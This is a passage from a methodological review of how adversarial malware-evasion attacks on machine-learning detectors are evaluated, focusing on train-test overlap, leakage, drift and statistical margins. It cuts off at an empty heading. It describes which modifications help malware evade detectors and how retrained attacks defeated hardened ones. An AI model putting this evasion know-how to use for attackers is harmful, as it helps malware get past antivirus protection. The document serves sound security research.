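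The comparison has other weaknesses that could matter more. When the detector and MalGAN shared training data, Hu and Tan's random forest caught 0.19% of the malware that MalGAN had modified, while Hoang and colleagues' random forest caught 31.80%. This gap is about fifty times the gap between Hu and Tan's two splits. Hoang and colleagues used a much smaller collection with different features, and they trained MalGAN for 20 epochs. Hu and Tan's version needed about 40 epochs before detection settled near zero, so Hoang and colleagues may have stopped training too early.

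Before any modification, the random forest caught 94.74% of the test malware in the Mal-D2GAN experiment and 97.10% in the MalGAN experiment, so the two attacks also faced different forests, different test files, or both.

### Benign material that the detector already knows

Some attacks modify malware by adding content from harmless programs, which Rashid and Such call donors. If the detector trained on the donors, it has learned to associate their content with the label "benign", so adding that content should lower the malware's score more than adding similar content from programs the detector did not train on. The measured evasion rate would then overstate the success of an attacker whose donors were not in the training data.

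Louthánová and colleagues tested two attacks that used a pool of 100 sections from benign programs. They generated malware variants against MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, then submitted the variants to commercial antivirus products. The more successful attack had an average evasion rate of 10.92% across nine products, ranging from 1.23% to 43.62%. Some vendors may have trained their products on the same benign programs, but only the vendors could check.

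Researchers who train their own detector can measure the effect directly. They would run the same attack with two donor pools of equal size and similar origin, one taken from the detector's benign training files and the other from files the detector has never processed. If the malware, detector and query budget stay the same, the difference between the two evasion rates estimates how much the attack benefits from donors in the training data. Repeating the test with several pools would show how much of the difference is due to chance, since a single unusually useful donor could determine the result.

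Hardening the detector can reverse the effect of overlap. If defenders retrain it on variants that contain a donor's content and are labeled malicious, the detector may come to associate that content with malware. Later attacks that use the same donor would then succeed less often than attacks that use a new one.

### Variants of one seed sample on both sides of a hardening test

An attack can produce many variants of one seed program. If researchers hardening a detector split these variants at random between retraining and testing, the detector will probably train on some variants of a program and be tested on others. It can then do well by recognising the program, even if it has learned nothing that would help it detect a different one.

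The chance of this is easy to work out. Suppose each seed has $k$ variants and each variant independently has a probability $r$ of going into the retraining set. A variant in the test set has $k-1$ siblings, and the chance that at least one of them is in the retraining set is

$$1-(1-r)^{k-1}$$

If each seed has two variants and 80% of all variants are used for retraining, a test variant has an 80% chance of sharing its seed with a variant in the retraining set. With five variants per seed, the chance is 99.8%.

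Suppose the hardened detector catches 95% of variants with a sibling in the retraining set and 60% of variants without one. With five variants per seed, a random split would give a detection rate of about 95%. Keeping each seed's whole lineage on one side of the split would lower the rate to 60%. The higher rate is the right one for a vendor that wants to stop new variants of malware it already knows, but it makes the detector look far more robust against other malware than it is.

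Anderson and colleagues avoided this overlap by testing their hardened detector on held-out ransomware. After Hu and Tan retrained a random forest on MalGAN's variants, it caught 100% of the modified malware from both the training and test sets. This result is harder to interpret because they don't state whether the variants used for retraining came from the same original programs as those in the test. MalGAN takes a random input along with each malware sample, so it can produce different variants of the same program.

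Lineage overlap could explain the 100% detection rate, but so could a weakness in the attack. If MalGAN adds similar features to every program, the detector can learn to recognise those additions regardless of the seed program. Keeping all variants of a seed in either the training set or the test set would distinguish the two explanations. The detection rate would fall sharply if the detector had only memorised programs, but stay near 100% if it had learned to recognise MalGAN's additions.

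Even then, a perfect score would apply only to the version of the attack that produced the retraining data. When Hu and Tan retrained MalGAN against the hardened forest, detection fell to 0% within one epoch. They alternated between retraining the detector and retraining the attack ten times, with the same result. Hoang and colleagues likewise report that five types of detector reached 100% detection after hardening. Once each attack had retrained, the random forest caught 0.29% of Mal-D2GAN's variants, 16.96% of MalGAN's and 100% of those from a third attack, Mal-LSGAN. Researchers reporting a robustness test therefore have to specify whether the attack could adapt and whether the seeds were new.

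### Is shared data realistic?

Hu and Tan give the main argument for allowing some overlap. Attackers and antivirus vendors won't have identical data, but if both collect from public sources, they will have some files in common. Hu and Tan conclude that MalGAN's performance in practice would lie between its results in the shared and separate splits.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker has some of the detector's training files, because anyone can get public malware collections and ordinary software. A study that removes every file the two datasets share may therefore model an attacker who knows less than real attackers do.

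But a real attacker could do worse than the separate split suggests. Hu and Tan drew both halves from the same website, with the same mixture of programs, whereas real attackers may have far fewer files, or files of a different kind. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) proposes a way to test attacks when the surrogate's training conditions differ from the victim's, and reports that a mismatch in class proportions can greatly reduce an attack's effectiveness.

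A study can report results for both shared and separate training data without deciding how much overlap is typical. The researchers train one detector and fix its threshold. They then train the attack twice, once on the detector's training files and once on an equally large set of other files from the same source, and test both versions on the same held-out malware. This avoids the main confound in Hu and Tan's comparison because the detector and the amount of attack data stay the same. If the evasion rates are 70% with shared data and 55% with separate data, sharing added 15 percentage points. Intermediate runs, in which the attack has a quarter or half of the detector's files, would show whether the gain rises steadily or comes mostly from the first few shared files.

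Each rate also needs a description of the attacker it represents. Rashid and Such describe an attacker who has the target's training data as a case in which sensitive information has leaked. A fully shared split represents that attacker, and a separate split represents one who collected data independently. A further run with data from another source would cover attackers who have different kinds of files from the vendor's, not just different files of the same kind.

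For attacks that use a surrogate, it also helps to report success against both the surrogate and the target, as *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* does. If an attack fools its surrogate 90% of the time in both conditions but fools the target 70% of the time with shared data and 55% with separate data, the 15-point difference comes from how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

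## How have published studies divided their samples?

How researchers divided their files determines whether any of these overlaps affected a published evasion rate. Some researchers explain the division clearly enough in one sentence, while others give only the number of files. Those who omit the explanation may still have separated their files properly, so the omission isn't evidence of leakage. When Arp and colleagues reviewed security papers for common errors, they marked such cases "unclear from text" instead of counting them as errors, which is a sensible rule for evasion studies too.

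The table applies it to seven studies. One of them, *MERLIN* (Quertier, Marais and colleagues, 2022), trained reinforcement-learning agents against three machine-learning detectors and a commercial antivirus product. Another, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), ran five existing attack tools on a large malware collection to produce a public set of evasive files. Both studies attacked EMBER, as did Song and colleagues. EMBER is a public detector made of decision trees, which its developers trained on a dataset of the same name.

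| Study | Attack training set | Attack test set | Detector training data | Are the test files separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2018 | About 1,400 to 49,800 files per agent | 200 files per collection | 100,000 files | Stated for attack and detector |
| Song and colleagues, 2020 preprint | None in advance; the attack learns during the test | 5,000 files | Ready-made models | No held-out set described; unclear for the detector |
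| Quertier and colleagues, 2022, open detectors | 1,000 files | 500 files | Ready-made models and one of their own | Implied for the attack; not stated for the detectors |
| Quertier and colleagues, 2022, commercial product | 100 files | 50 files | Known only to the vendor | Implied for the attack; unknown for the detector |
| Hoang and colleagues, 2025 | 80% of 20,000 files | The other 20% | The same 80% | Stated, but attack and detector share training files |
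| Ponte and colleagues, 2026 | None; the attack searches each file separately | 5,000 files | 80% of about 750,000 files | Stated for the detector |
| McFadden and colleagues, 2026 | Half of each training year's files | Malware from the following year | The other half | Stated; leaving out the few shared files barely changed the result |
| Košťál and Jureček, 2026 | Differs by tool, partly unstated | The whole collection | EMBER's 2018 dataset | No held-out set described; unclear for the detector |

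The detectors and attacks in the studies from 2018 to 2022 are outdated, but researchers still use the studies' software and quote their reported rates.

### Separate files, but few of them

Anderson and colleagues gave the clearest early description of how they divided their samples. They held back 200 files per collection from both the detector and the agent, which is too few to measure the small differences they found.

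Quertier and colleagues credit an earlier conference paper from Anderson's team with an evasion rate of 16% on 200 held-out samples. If those samples were a random draw from the malware of interest, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{200}} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

The true rate could therefore plausibly be between 11% and 21%. The 2018 paper compares the trained agent with random choice, and the difference between their rates is less certain than either rate alone. The margin in the next table is calculated as if each method had attacked its own 200 files.

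| Collection | Trained agent | Random choice | Agent's lead | 95% margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusShare | 24% | 23% | 1 point | ±8 points |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 3 points | ±6 points |
| Virut | 10% | 9% | 1 point | ±6 points |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% | 1 point | ±8 points |
| All four together | 16.3% | 14.8% | 1.5 points | ±3.5 points |

Every margin is larger than the lead beside it. The true margins would be slightly wider, because Anderson and colleagues excluded files that the detector missed before modification, so each rate is based on somewhat fewer than 200 files.

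Both methods attacked the same files, which can make the comparison more precise. The result then depends on how many files only one method got past the detector. On ransomware, the agent succeeded with about 24 files and random choice with about 18. If the agent succeeded with all 18 of those and six more, a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If nine files got past the detector only with the agent and three only with random choice, the chance is about 15%. Anderson and colleagues published only the totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

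Some results suggest that the agent learned something. It was ahead on all four collections, which would happen about one time in sixteen if the methods were equally good and never tied. It also tended to succeed with fewer modifications. The median was 4 against 5.5 on Virut and 1.5 against 2.5 on BrowseFox, though the two methods were equal on VirusShare. These medians cover only the files that evaded detection, which may not be the same files for both methods. Training probably made the agent a little faster, but showing a one-point gain in the evasion rate would take a much larger test. Reducing the margin of error on VirusShare to one point would take about 14,000 separate files for each method.

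Košťál and Jureček also uploaded modified files to VirusTotal, which runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines. For the VirusShare collection, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 to 26 after the agent's changes and from 54 to 16 after random ones. They interpret this as a sign that the agent's policy did not transfer well to antivirus products. The ransomware median also ended lower after random changes, but it fell from 44.5 to 9.5 with those changes and from 52.5 to 16.5 with the agent's. Because the starting medians differ, the two methods' ransomware figures must have come from different sets of files, and part of the difference between them existed before any file was modified.

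The agent also represented each program using much the same features as the detector, and Anderson and colleagues expected this to produce better results than an attacker could count on in practice. Holding files back did not remove this advantage, and no other way of dividing the files would have.

### What the hardening test could not separate

Anderson and colleagues kept the seed samples separate in their hardening experiment, but the ransomware evasion rate fell only from 12% to 8%, a difference of about eight of the 200 held-out files. If the two measurements are treated as independent, the reduction is 4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6, so it could be due to chance.

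They also found a flaw that splitting by seed sample can't fix. The library they used to modify files leaves recognisable traces, such as unusual section names. All 1,543 variants used for retraining were labelled malicious and had passed through this library, so the retrained detector could have learned to recognise those traces. The agent modified the held-out files with the same library, so a detector that had learned only to spot the traces would have done better on those files too, without getting any better at recognising malware modified with another tool.

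Anderson and colleagues warned other researchers about this. Running harmless programs through the same library would show whether the hardened detector starts to flag them. Anderson and colleagues also reused the agent they had trained against the original detector, so the 8% is the rate for an attacker who doesn't adapt to the hardened one.

### When the wording only implies a split

Quertier and colleagues report using 1,000 malicious files for training and 500 for testing against the open detectors. They used 100 and 50 against the commercial product, because it took much longer to return a verdict. The training and test sets seem to have been separate, although the researchers don't say so outright.

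All the files came from BODMAS, a public collection of 57,293 malware samples. This makes it possible to estimate how much harm a careless draw could have done. If the researchers had picked the two sets independently at random from the whole collection, and never checked for repeats, they would have expected

$$500 \times \frac{1{,}000}{57{,}293} \approx 9$$

test files to appear in the training set as well. That is less than 2% of the test. Even if the attack did 50 points better on files it had trained on, the overlap would raise the reported rate by less than one point. The estimate covers exact copies only. Near-duplicates could be much more common, and a draw from a small part of the collection would produce more repeats.

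They trained two agents. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the reward from each modification and chooses the modification with the highest estimate. REINFORCE learns the probability of choosing each modification, adjusting it based on the results of whole sequences. The table gives the agents' evasion rates. "Grayscale" is the team's own detector, which turns a file into an image and classifies the image.

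| Detector | DQN, training | DQN, test | REINFORCE, training | REINFORCE, test | Random choice, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 96% | 100% | not given | 100% | 76% |
| Grayscale | 90% | 98% | not given | 100% | 90% |
| EMBER | 40% | 67% | 54.7% | 80% | 25% |
| Commercial product | 61% | 30% | 63% | 70% | 50% |

In most cases the agents did better on the test files than on the training files, but this does not rule out memorisation or show whether the two sets were separate. The training rates include the agents' first, clumsy attempts, whereas the test rates come from agents that had finished learning. The test rates could therefore be higher even if every test file had also been a training file.

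On EMBER's test files, DQN kept applying the same kind of modification until the file evaded the detector, and it did the same against MalConv. An agent that treats every file alike can't be recalling what worked on a particular one, so even a large overlap between training and test files would have had little effect on DQN's 67% evasion rate on EMBER. Its 42-point lead over random choice is also far larger than the sampling error on that difference, which is about 6 points for 500 files. This argument doesn't cover REINFORCE, which used a wider range of modifications.

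The test against the commercial product used 50 files, so each file counts for two percentage points. REINFORCE evaded detection with 35 files and random choice with 25, a lead of 20 points with a margin of error of about 19. This lead is suggestive, but a handful of different outcomes would have erased it. DQN's fall from 61% in training to 30% in the test is too large to be due to chance. Quertier and colleagues attribute it to the product's yes-or-no verdicts. In their account, the agent received a reward only when the verdict changed, so it assigned all the credit to the last modification and then used only that one. This explanation fits what the agent did in the test.

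The paper reports REINFORCE's evasion rate against EMBER as 74.2% in the introduction but 80% in the results section, a difference of 29 files out of 500. It is unclear which figure is correct. REINFORCE beats random choice by a wide margin on either one, but a later study's improvement over this baseline could differ by almost six points depending on which figure it uses.

Quertier and colleagues collected harmless material from 5,000 benign files for the agents to insert, and they mention that "while testing" they cut the collection down to the most effective items. The phrase could mean that they did this during development, on training files, which would be ordinary tuning, or on the 500 test files, in which case the test results helped to shape the attack. Even then, the trained agents would not necessarily have gained an advantage over random choice, since a random agent drawing on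 the same reduced collection would have benefited too.

### One pool for everything

In their 2020 preprint, Song and colleagues ran every attack on the machine-learning detectors with the same 5,000 files from VirusTotal, and they describe no held-out set. Their MAB-Malware attack had an evasion rate of 97.72% against MalConv and 74.4% against EMBER. These details come from the preprint; Song and colleagues published a version with a different subtitle at the ASIA CCS conference in 2022.

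The lack of a held-out set would be a serious fault in a test of a learned policy, but it matters less for an online learner such as MAB-Malware because each file is normally new to it. The exception is when a variant evades the detector but no longer behaves like the original file. The original then goes back into the queue, so the attack may try it again after learning from other files.

The rates support the claim that these files can be made to evade these detectors with MAB-Malware's action set and limit on attempts, provided the functionality check is reliable. They also suggest that a fresh copy of MAB-Malware should do about as well on another 5,000 files chosen in the same way. Because the rates are averages over a run in which the attack was still learning, they don't show how well it would do after the first 5,000 files. To measure that, Song and colleagues could have held back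 some files, stopped the learning after the main run, and then attacked the held-back files.

Song and colleagues compared their attack with software released by Anderson and colleagues, in which an agent has to learn a policy. They don't specify which files trained the agent. If it trained on the same 5,000 files used in the test, the test should have overstated its evasion rate. But that rate was almost the same with learning as with random choice, so any advantage from familiar files must have been small.

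Košťál and Jureček likewise attacked their whole collection, because they wanted to turn as many files as possible into evasive ones. In the part sorted by malware family, EMBER originally detected 18,750 files, and 18,441 of these (98.35%) ended up with a variant that it missed. In the part sorted by malware type, the figure was 23,239 of 25,204 (92.20%).

Košťál and Jureček's 98.35% is not directly comparable with MAB-Malware's 74.4%, because it combines the results of five tools run in six configurations. They used EMBER's own scores to choose the best variant of each file, so a file counts as a success if the chosen variant evades, even when the other configurations failed on it. This method is sound for building a dataset, but it gives a poor estimate of how one attack would do on new files. They say that comparing the tools was not a primary goal, and they didn't check whether the modified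 programs still worked.

They retrained one of the tools, MalwareTotal, against EMBER and trained another version against a newer detector, EMBER2024. Their description of the setup doesn't name the training files for either version, which may have come from the same collection as the seed samples. This hardly matters for the dataset, because an evasive variant is just as evasive if the tool trained on its seed sample. It would matter to anyone who used MalwareTotal's success rate in the experiment as evidence of how the tool would perform on new malware.

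Before the main run, they tried the tools on a smaller set of 3,500 files. They kept every tool after this trial. Dropping the weaker ones could have biased the final result if the same files appeared again in the main run.

The collection Košťál and Jureček describe also contained repeats. The part sorted by type had 40,919 Windows programs that EMBER could process, but only 34,327 were distinct because some files were in more than one folder. About 16% of the entries were surplus copies. They worked from the distinct files. Splitting the folders' contents at random without removing the copies would have put some of the same programs in both the training and test sets.

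One tool, Pesidious, sometimes returned an identical output for several different input files. This happened 332 times in the family part and 2,143 times in the type part, and the researchers rejected the repeated outputs they found. If these had been kept for a hardening test, the same modified file could have appeared in both the retraining set and the test set, even after a careful split by seed sample, because it could have come from a different seed in each set.

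### Detectors that someone else trained

Anderson and colleagues trained their own detector, so they could keep the test files out of its training data. Many later researchers download a pretrained detector, which makes results easier to compare but means they can't control which files it was trained on.

Dates sometimes show whether a detector could have trained on the test files. EMBER's public datasets contain files from 2017 and 2018, while the malware in BODMAS, the collection used by Quertier and colleagues, was collected between August 2019 and September 2020, so most of it is probably not in EMBER. However, an older detector may be weaker on newer malware. Quertier and colleagues noticed that malware from some other open collections evaded detection more easily than the BODMAS files, and they suspected that age was the reason.

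The detection rate before modification is a rough indication of whether EMBER was trained on files in Košťál and Jureček's collection. EMBER detected only 42.1% of the unmodified family-sorted files, while its developers reported a rate above 92% on their 2017 data at a similarly strict threshold. A detector usually does well on its own training files, so most of the family-sorted malware was probably not among them. EMBER detected 73.4% of the type-sorted files, so more of those could have been in its training data.

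Song and colleagues took ready-made versions of EMBER and MalConv from a 2019 competition and don't report whether these models had been trained on any of the study's 5,000 files. They accepted only files that more than 80% of VirusTotal's engines flagged, and malware this widely recognised is likely to turn up in training collections. Any overlap would more probably have lowered MAB-Malware's evasion rate than raised it.

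### How often security papers use data they should not have

Seven studies are too few to show how common leakage is. The best available count comes from Arp and colleagues, who examined 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years. They found data snooping clearly present in 57% of the papers and at least partly present in 73%, or 22 papers. The other eight either had none or were too vague to judge.

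Two reviewers read each paper, with a third to settle disputes, and they gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers' initial judgements agreed well. The main limit on these percentages is that Arp and colleagues count three groups of practices as data snooping.

Test snooping is any use of the test set before the final evaluation. It includes tuning settings on the test files and milder errors, such as choosing features or calculating a scaling factor from the whole dataset before splitting it. Temporal snooping means ignoring time, for example by training a detector on malware newer than the files it is tested on. Arp and colleagues also count the use of old, well-known datasets as temporal snooping, since researchers know from earlier work what succeeds on them. Selective snooping means cleaning the data with information that a real user would lack.

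A paper can therefore belong to the 57% without having trained on a single test file. The papers were also chosen as representative examples, not drawn at random. Six of them are about malware detection, and malware evasion is not among the listed topics. The survey is good evidence that careful security researchers often let information leak into their tests, but it does not estimate how many evasion rates are too high, or by how much.

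The categories are awkward to apply to tests of attacks, as Song and colleagues' pool shows. Arp and colleagues give two examples of selective snooping that closely resemble the pool's entry rules: dropping files that too few antivirus engines detect, and keeping only files that an automated analysis system can process. Removing the doubtful files makes the task easier in a test of a detector but may make it harder in a test of an attack, because the remaining malware is what detectors recognise best. The requirement that each file show malicious behaviour in a sandbox is also needed to check whether a modified file still works.

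Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the 30 papers, and 49 of the 135 they contacted replied. 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

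## How large is the effect of overlap where it has been measured?

McFadden and colleagues measured the effect most directly. When they removed the overlapping test files, the evasion rate of REPLICANT, their learned attack on Android malware detectors, fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. Few other evasion studies report separate rates for files the attack trained on and files it didn't. In those that do, most of the gaps are small, but one older attack did 44 points better on its training files.

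### Removing the shared files

McFadden and colleagues used Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They split each training year randomly into two halves, one for the attack (2021a and 2022a) and one for the target detector (2021b and 2022b). The test malware comes from the year after the target's training data.

In most combinations of attack policy and detector, the policy was not trained on the test files. The exception is a policy trained on 2022a that attacks a detector trained on 2021b. The test malware for that detector comes from 2022, so some of it is also in 2022a. McFadden and colleagues calculated the evasion rate for this combination with and without the shared files.

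The experiment covered seven types of detector and five random seeds. It used Drebin, a set of 10,000 yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. One result covers matched pairs, in which the surrogate and target have the same design, and the other covers every combination of surrogate and target design.

| Surrogate and target | All test files | Without shared files | Change | Implied gap between seen and unseen files |
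|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched designs | 98.16% | 98.11% | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
| All combinations | 86.27% | 86.11% | 0.16 points | 0.3 points |

The last column is an estimate, because the paper doesn't give the number of shared files. 2022a is a random half of the year's apps, and the target had trained on neither half, so about half of the test files should be shared. The gap is then about twice the change, by the formula given earlier.

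Gaps this small can't be distinguished from zero. If the four years are about equal in size, 2022 has roughly 5,600 malicious apps. Detectors trained on 2021 data missed 63.8% of the 2022 malware on average, and the test included only malware that every detector caught, so it probably had no more than 2,000 files, half of them seen. At an evasion rate of 86%, the difference between two random groups of 1,000 files has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points, even after averaging over five seeds. The experiment is good evidence against a gap of five points, but a gap of one point could easily have gone unnoticed.

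The attack also could not have done much better on seen files in the matched pairs, because it succeeded on 98% of the unseen ones. The result for all combinations is more informative because the attack failed on almost 14% of the unseen files.

Another comparison in the same study supports the same conclusion. Policies trained on 2021a and on 2022a attacked the same 2021b detectors with the same 2022 malware. The 2021a policies had trained on none of the test files, and the 2022a policies had trained on about half. Between policies of the same design, evasion rates rose almost identically as the number of queries increased. The 2022a policies had also trained on more recent malware, but neither that nor the overlap made a visible difference.

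### Why this policy gained so little

REPLICANT had enough training to learn something about individual apps. Its policy trained for 25,000 episodes, each an attempt to get one app past the surrogate. If 2022a contains about 2,800 malicious apps, it made an average of about nine attempts per app. Anderson and colleagues' VirusShare agent, by contrast, can't have worked on most of its training files.

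However, the policy could get about as much reward from a general rule as from thousands of separate answers, one for each app, and a general rule is easier to learn. One neural network chose the modifications for all the apps, and a modification that makes one app look harmless often does the same for others. Choosing modifications at random had an evasion rate of 59.4% across the study's main experiments, so many modifications work without being tailored to an app.

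Training against a surrogate further reduces the value of memorising. McFadden and colleagues submitted the variants that had evaded the surrogate to the target unchanged. Across all their combinations of detectors, features and years, 43.3% evaded the target, compared with 78.8% when the policy could query the target and keep modifying the file. Even a policy that had memorised every variant that fooled the surrogate would therefore often fail against the target. An attack that trains directly against the target, as Anderson and colleagues' agents did, doesn't have this problem, so overlap could help it more.

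The result is also weak evidence about attacks with small training sets. With 50 apps instead of 2,800, the same 25,000 episodes would allow 500 attempts per app, and a network that receives 10,000 features could easily distinguish 50 apps. For the memorising attacker described earlier, the gap would be close to the full difference between 100% and the rate for random choice.

### Other attacks tested on seen and unseen files

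Hoang and colleagues report detection rates on both the training and test sets for three attacks against eight detectors. If the attacks had memorised their training files, the detectors should have caught a larger share of the modified malware in the test set. They caught a larger share in 11 of the 24 comparisons, a smaller share in 12, and the same share in one. The average difference was less than 0.1 points.

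The results for the original MalGAN are the most useful, because several detectors still caught a good part of its modified malware. A nearest-neighbour detector, which classifies a file by the most similar training files, caught 63.34% in the training set and 61.31% in the test set. A neural network caught 35.09% and 37.15%. These two differences are the largest in the study, and they have opposite signs. The test set had about 2,800 malicious files, so each difference is about as large as its 95% margin of error, and one or two differences like this would be expected by chance among 24.

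The attacks may still have memorised some of their training files. The detectors were trained on the same files, which could have made those files easier to detect and hidden the effect. Hu and Tan avoid this problem in a separate split, where the attack and the detector are trained on different files, but MalGAN evaded detection too often there for a large gap between training and test results to show.

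Hu and Tan found the 44-point gap, as described earlier, with a gradient-based attack whose surrogate they kept retraining on variants of the training malware. This one result shows that we can't assume a small gap for every attack.

Some studies make a related comparison but don't measure this gap. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* tests attacks that apply the same changes to every malicious file. It scores them on all the malware in the detector's initial training set, including files the attacker doesn't know, and reports similar results on later malware without giving the figures. An attack of this kind can't store a separate answer for each file, so one would expect a small gap.

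*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) compares several reinforcement-learning attacks on a decision-tree detector. It singles out the weakest attack for not exceeding an evasion rate of 70% during tuning, which implies that the others did. On the test set, the best attack reached 53.84%. The tuning results include the validation files used to choose settings, so this isn't a clean comparison of seen and unseen files. Choosing the best settings can inflate a rate by a few points, so a fall of more than 16 points probably has another cause as well, such as harder test files.

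### Newer malware makes every attack look better

Comparing an attack's results on old training files and new test files can give a badly wrong estimate of the overlap effect, because an old detector is weaker on newer malware. Detectors that McFadden and colleagues trained on 2021b missed 35.6% of the malware from 2021a, 63.8% from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024.

The next table gives evasion rates by the age of the test malware relative to the detector's training data. The share of seen files is an estimate that weights every combination of training years equally.

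| Test malware | REPLICANT | Random choice | Test files the policy had trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year as the detector's training data | 70.0% | 46.2% | About half |
| One year later | 78.7% | 58.9% | About an eighth |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 77.1% | None |
| Three years later | 95.4% | 87.6% | None |

The rates for one year later are up to half a point lower than in the study's main results. The last row covers only detectors trained on 2021 data, because Hypercube has no apps from 2025.

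REPLICANT had its lowest evasion rate where the overlap was greatest. In the first row, the test malware comes from the attack's half of the detector's training year. The policy had trained on all of these test files if its training data came from the same year, and on none of them if it came from the other year. Treating the first row as the result for seen files and the second as the result for unseen files would suggest that training on the test files lowered the evasion rate by almost nine points.

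Random choice doesn't learn from any file, yet its evasion rate rose by 12.7 points between the first two rows, so the rise must come mainly from the detectors and the test files. The test included only files that every detector caught, so the rise doesn't come from counting malware they had already missed. As malware changes, the files that an old detector still catches are probably closer to its threshold, so a smaller modification is enough to evade it.

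REPLICANT's lead over random choice shrank from 23.8 to 19.8 points between the first two rows. REPLICANT may have benefited from familiar files in the first row, but the lead also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% success. The attack's failure rate fell by 29% for REPLICANT and 24% for random choice, so on this measure REPLICANT improved slightly more as the overlap fell. The lead then dropped to 12.3 points in the third row, although there was little overlap left to remove.

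Drift can also create a gap that looks like memorisation. If an attack is trained on malware from 2024 and tested on files from 2021, a detector trained in 2021 will probably be weaker on the attack's training files, so the attack would do better on them even if it had memorised nothing. The experiment that removed the shared files avoids both errors, because its seen and unseen files come from the same year and were split at random.

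Labelling can also matter more than overlap. In the main experiments, an app counted as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. When McFadden and colleagues required four, REPLICANT's evasion rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, an increase almost a hundred times as large as the change they found when they removed the shared files. They attribute the increase to a larger set of test files that all the detectors caught, and to better surrogates.

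### Overlap without a mistake in the dates

Drift is different from temporal leakage, which occurs when the training data is newer than the test data. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, separate temporal leakage from train-test overlap. They consider temporal leakage in a test always a design flaw, because nobody can train a detector on apps that don't exist yet. Overlap can occur even when the training data is older than the test data. For example, a developer may release a new version of an app with exactly the same features as last year's, so a detector in normal use will process some data that matches its training data.

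Temporal leakage can also occur without overlap. McFadden and colleagues trained some of their policies on malware from 2022 and tested them on malware from 2021. None of the test files were in the training data, but all of the training data was newer. This is less of a flaw for an attack than for a detector, since an attacker in 2022 can still try to reuse a program from 2021.

### What overlap did to Android detectors

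Liu and colleagues measured how overlap affects malware detectors, not how it affects attacks. Both case studies used older apps for training and newer ones for testing. They removed the test apps that matched a training app and scored the same trained detectors again. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malware a detector catches and the share of harmless apps it lets through. Unlike some other scores, it doesn't change just because the proportion of malware does.

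The first case study used Chen and colleagues' work on a detector that is retrained every month after analysts label the apps whose classification is least certain. Liu and colleagues counted a test app as overlapping if its features were identical to those of an app in the training data. About 10% to 40% of test apps overlapped in one dataset, and 10% to 30% in the other. The training sets differed between detectors because different apps had been labeled for each. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every test app that matched any detector's training data, so that all the detectors were tested on the same apps.

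With 50 newly labelled apps a month, the balanced accuracy of Chen and colleagues' detector fell from 92.59% to 90.15% on the first dataset and from 84.84% to 71.94% on the second. It still beat the best older method on both datasets with every labelling budget. But on the second dataset its lead with 50 labels shrank from 9.37 to 0.86 points, so most of the apparent improvement there had come from familiar apps.

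The second case study was Liu and colleagues' own comparison of a random forest with a graph neural network, which learns from a map of the order in which an app's code can run. The forest receives a list of 2,970 features for each app, so they counted identical lists as overlap. For the graph network, they counted nearly identical numerical summaries, which the network produced for each app. They set the similarity threshold separately for each of eight test periods to make the two definitions agree as closely as possible, then removed the apps that met either definition, between 53% and 76% of the test apps.

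After the removal, the forest's average balanced accuracy fell from 92.6% to 67.8%, and the graph network's fell from 89.9% to 77.1%. The forest had been ahead in all eight periods, but the graph network was ahead in seven of them after the removal.

The first test period, with 480 malicious apps, illustrates why the order changed. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Detector | Missed among 388 overlapping malicious apps | Missed among the other 92 | Missed in total |
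|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 9 (2%) | 67 (73%) | 76 (16%) |
| Graph network | 44 (11%) | 37 (40%) | 81 (17%) |

The forest was much better at recognising familiar malware, and the graph network was much better at recognising the rest. Because 81% of the malware was familiar, the forest scored slightly higher overall. In the first case study, Chen and colleagues' detector outperformed the older methods both on the full test set and after the overlapping samples were removed, so the overlap changed only the size of its lead.

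The forest was arguably the better detector, because in practice a detector has to judge familiar apps too. Liu and colleagues argue that simpler tools, such as signatures of known malware, can handle those apps. To test this, they built a hypothetical system that gives a familiar app the majority label of its matches in the training data and passes only the other apps to the machine-learning model. On the complete test data, this system did better with the graph network than with the forest, and also better than the forest alone. Their argument is convincing for a vendor that already has a good way to recognise known apps, but a user who has only one of the two detectors might still do better with the forest.

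The fall in scores probably overstates how much the detectors gained from memorising. The remaining test apps differ from everything in the training data, so they may have been harder for any detector. Drift contributes to this, since newer apps have fewer matches. When Liu and colleagues kept the first training set fixed, the share of test apps with features identical to a training app's fell from 41% in the first test period to 3% in the last. A study could isolate the benefit of training on the matching apps by removing them from the training data and scoring the retrained detectors on the same test apps.

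Identical features also don't guarantee that two apps are alike. Liu and colleagues found two apps with the same 2,970 features, a papercraft app that no antivirus engine flagged and a radio app that nine flagged. The apps' developers had used the same toolkit, and the apps differed in web-page code that the features didn't cover.

This kind of match may also have affected the REPLICANT experiment. McFadden and colleagues removed the test apps that were also in the attack's training data, but some of the remaining apps may have had the same features as a training app. The policy receives only an app's features, so it can't tell two such apps apart. In Liu and colleagues' second case study, 27% to 54% of test apps had the same features as a training app. If half of REPLICANT's supposedly unseen apps had such a match, the true gap for all combinations would be about 0.6 points instead of 0.3.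 For the true gap to be five points, about 94% of those apps would need a match.

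## How can overlap be detected?

Liu and colleagues could measure how overlap affected Android detectors because they could compare every test app with the training apps. A researcher with complete file lists can run four checks, starting with the easiest. They can look for exact copies, then look for near-duplicates and identical features, then compare malware families and dates, and finally trace each variant to its seed sample. Without the lists, the only evidence is how the attack behaves on different files.

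### Exact copies

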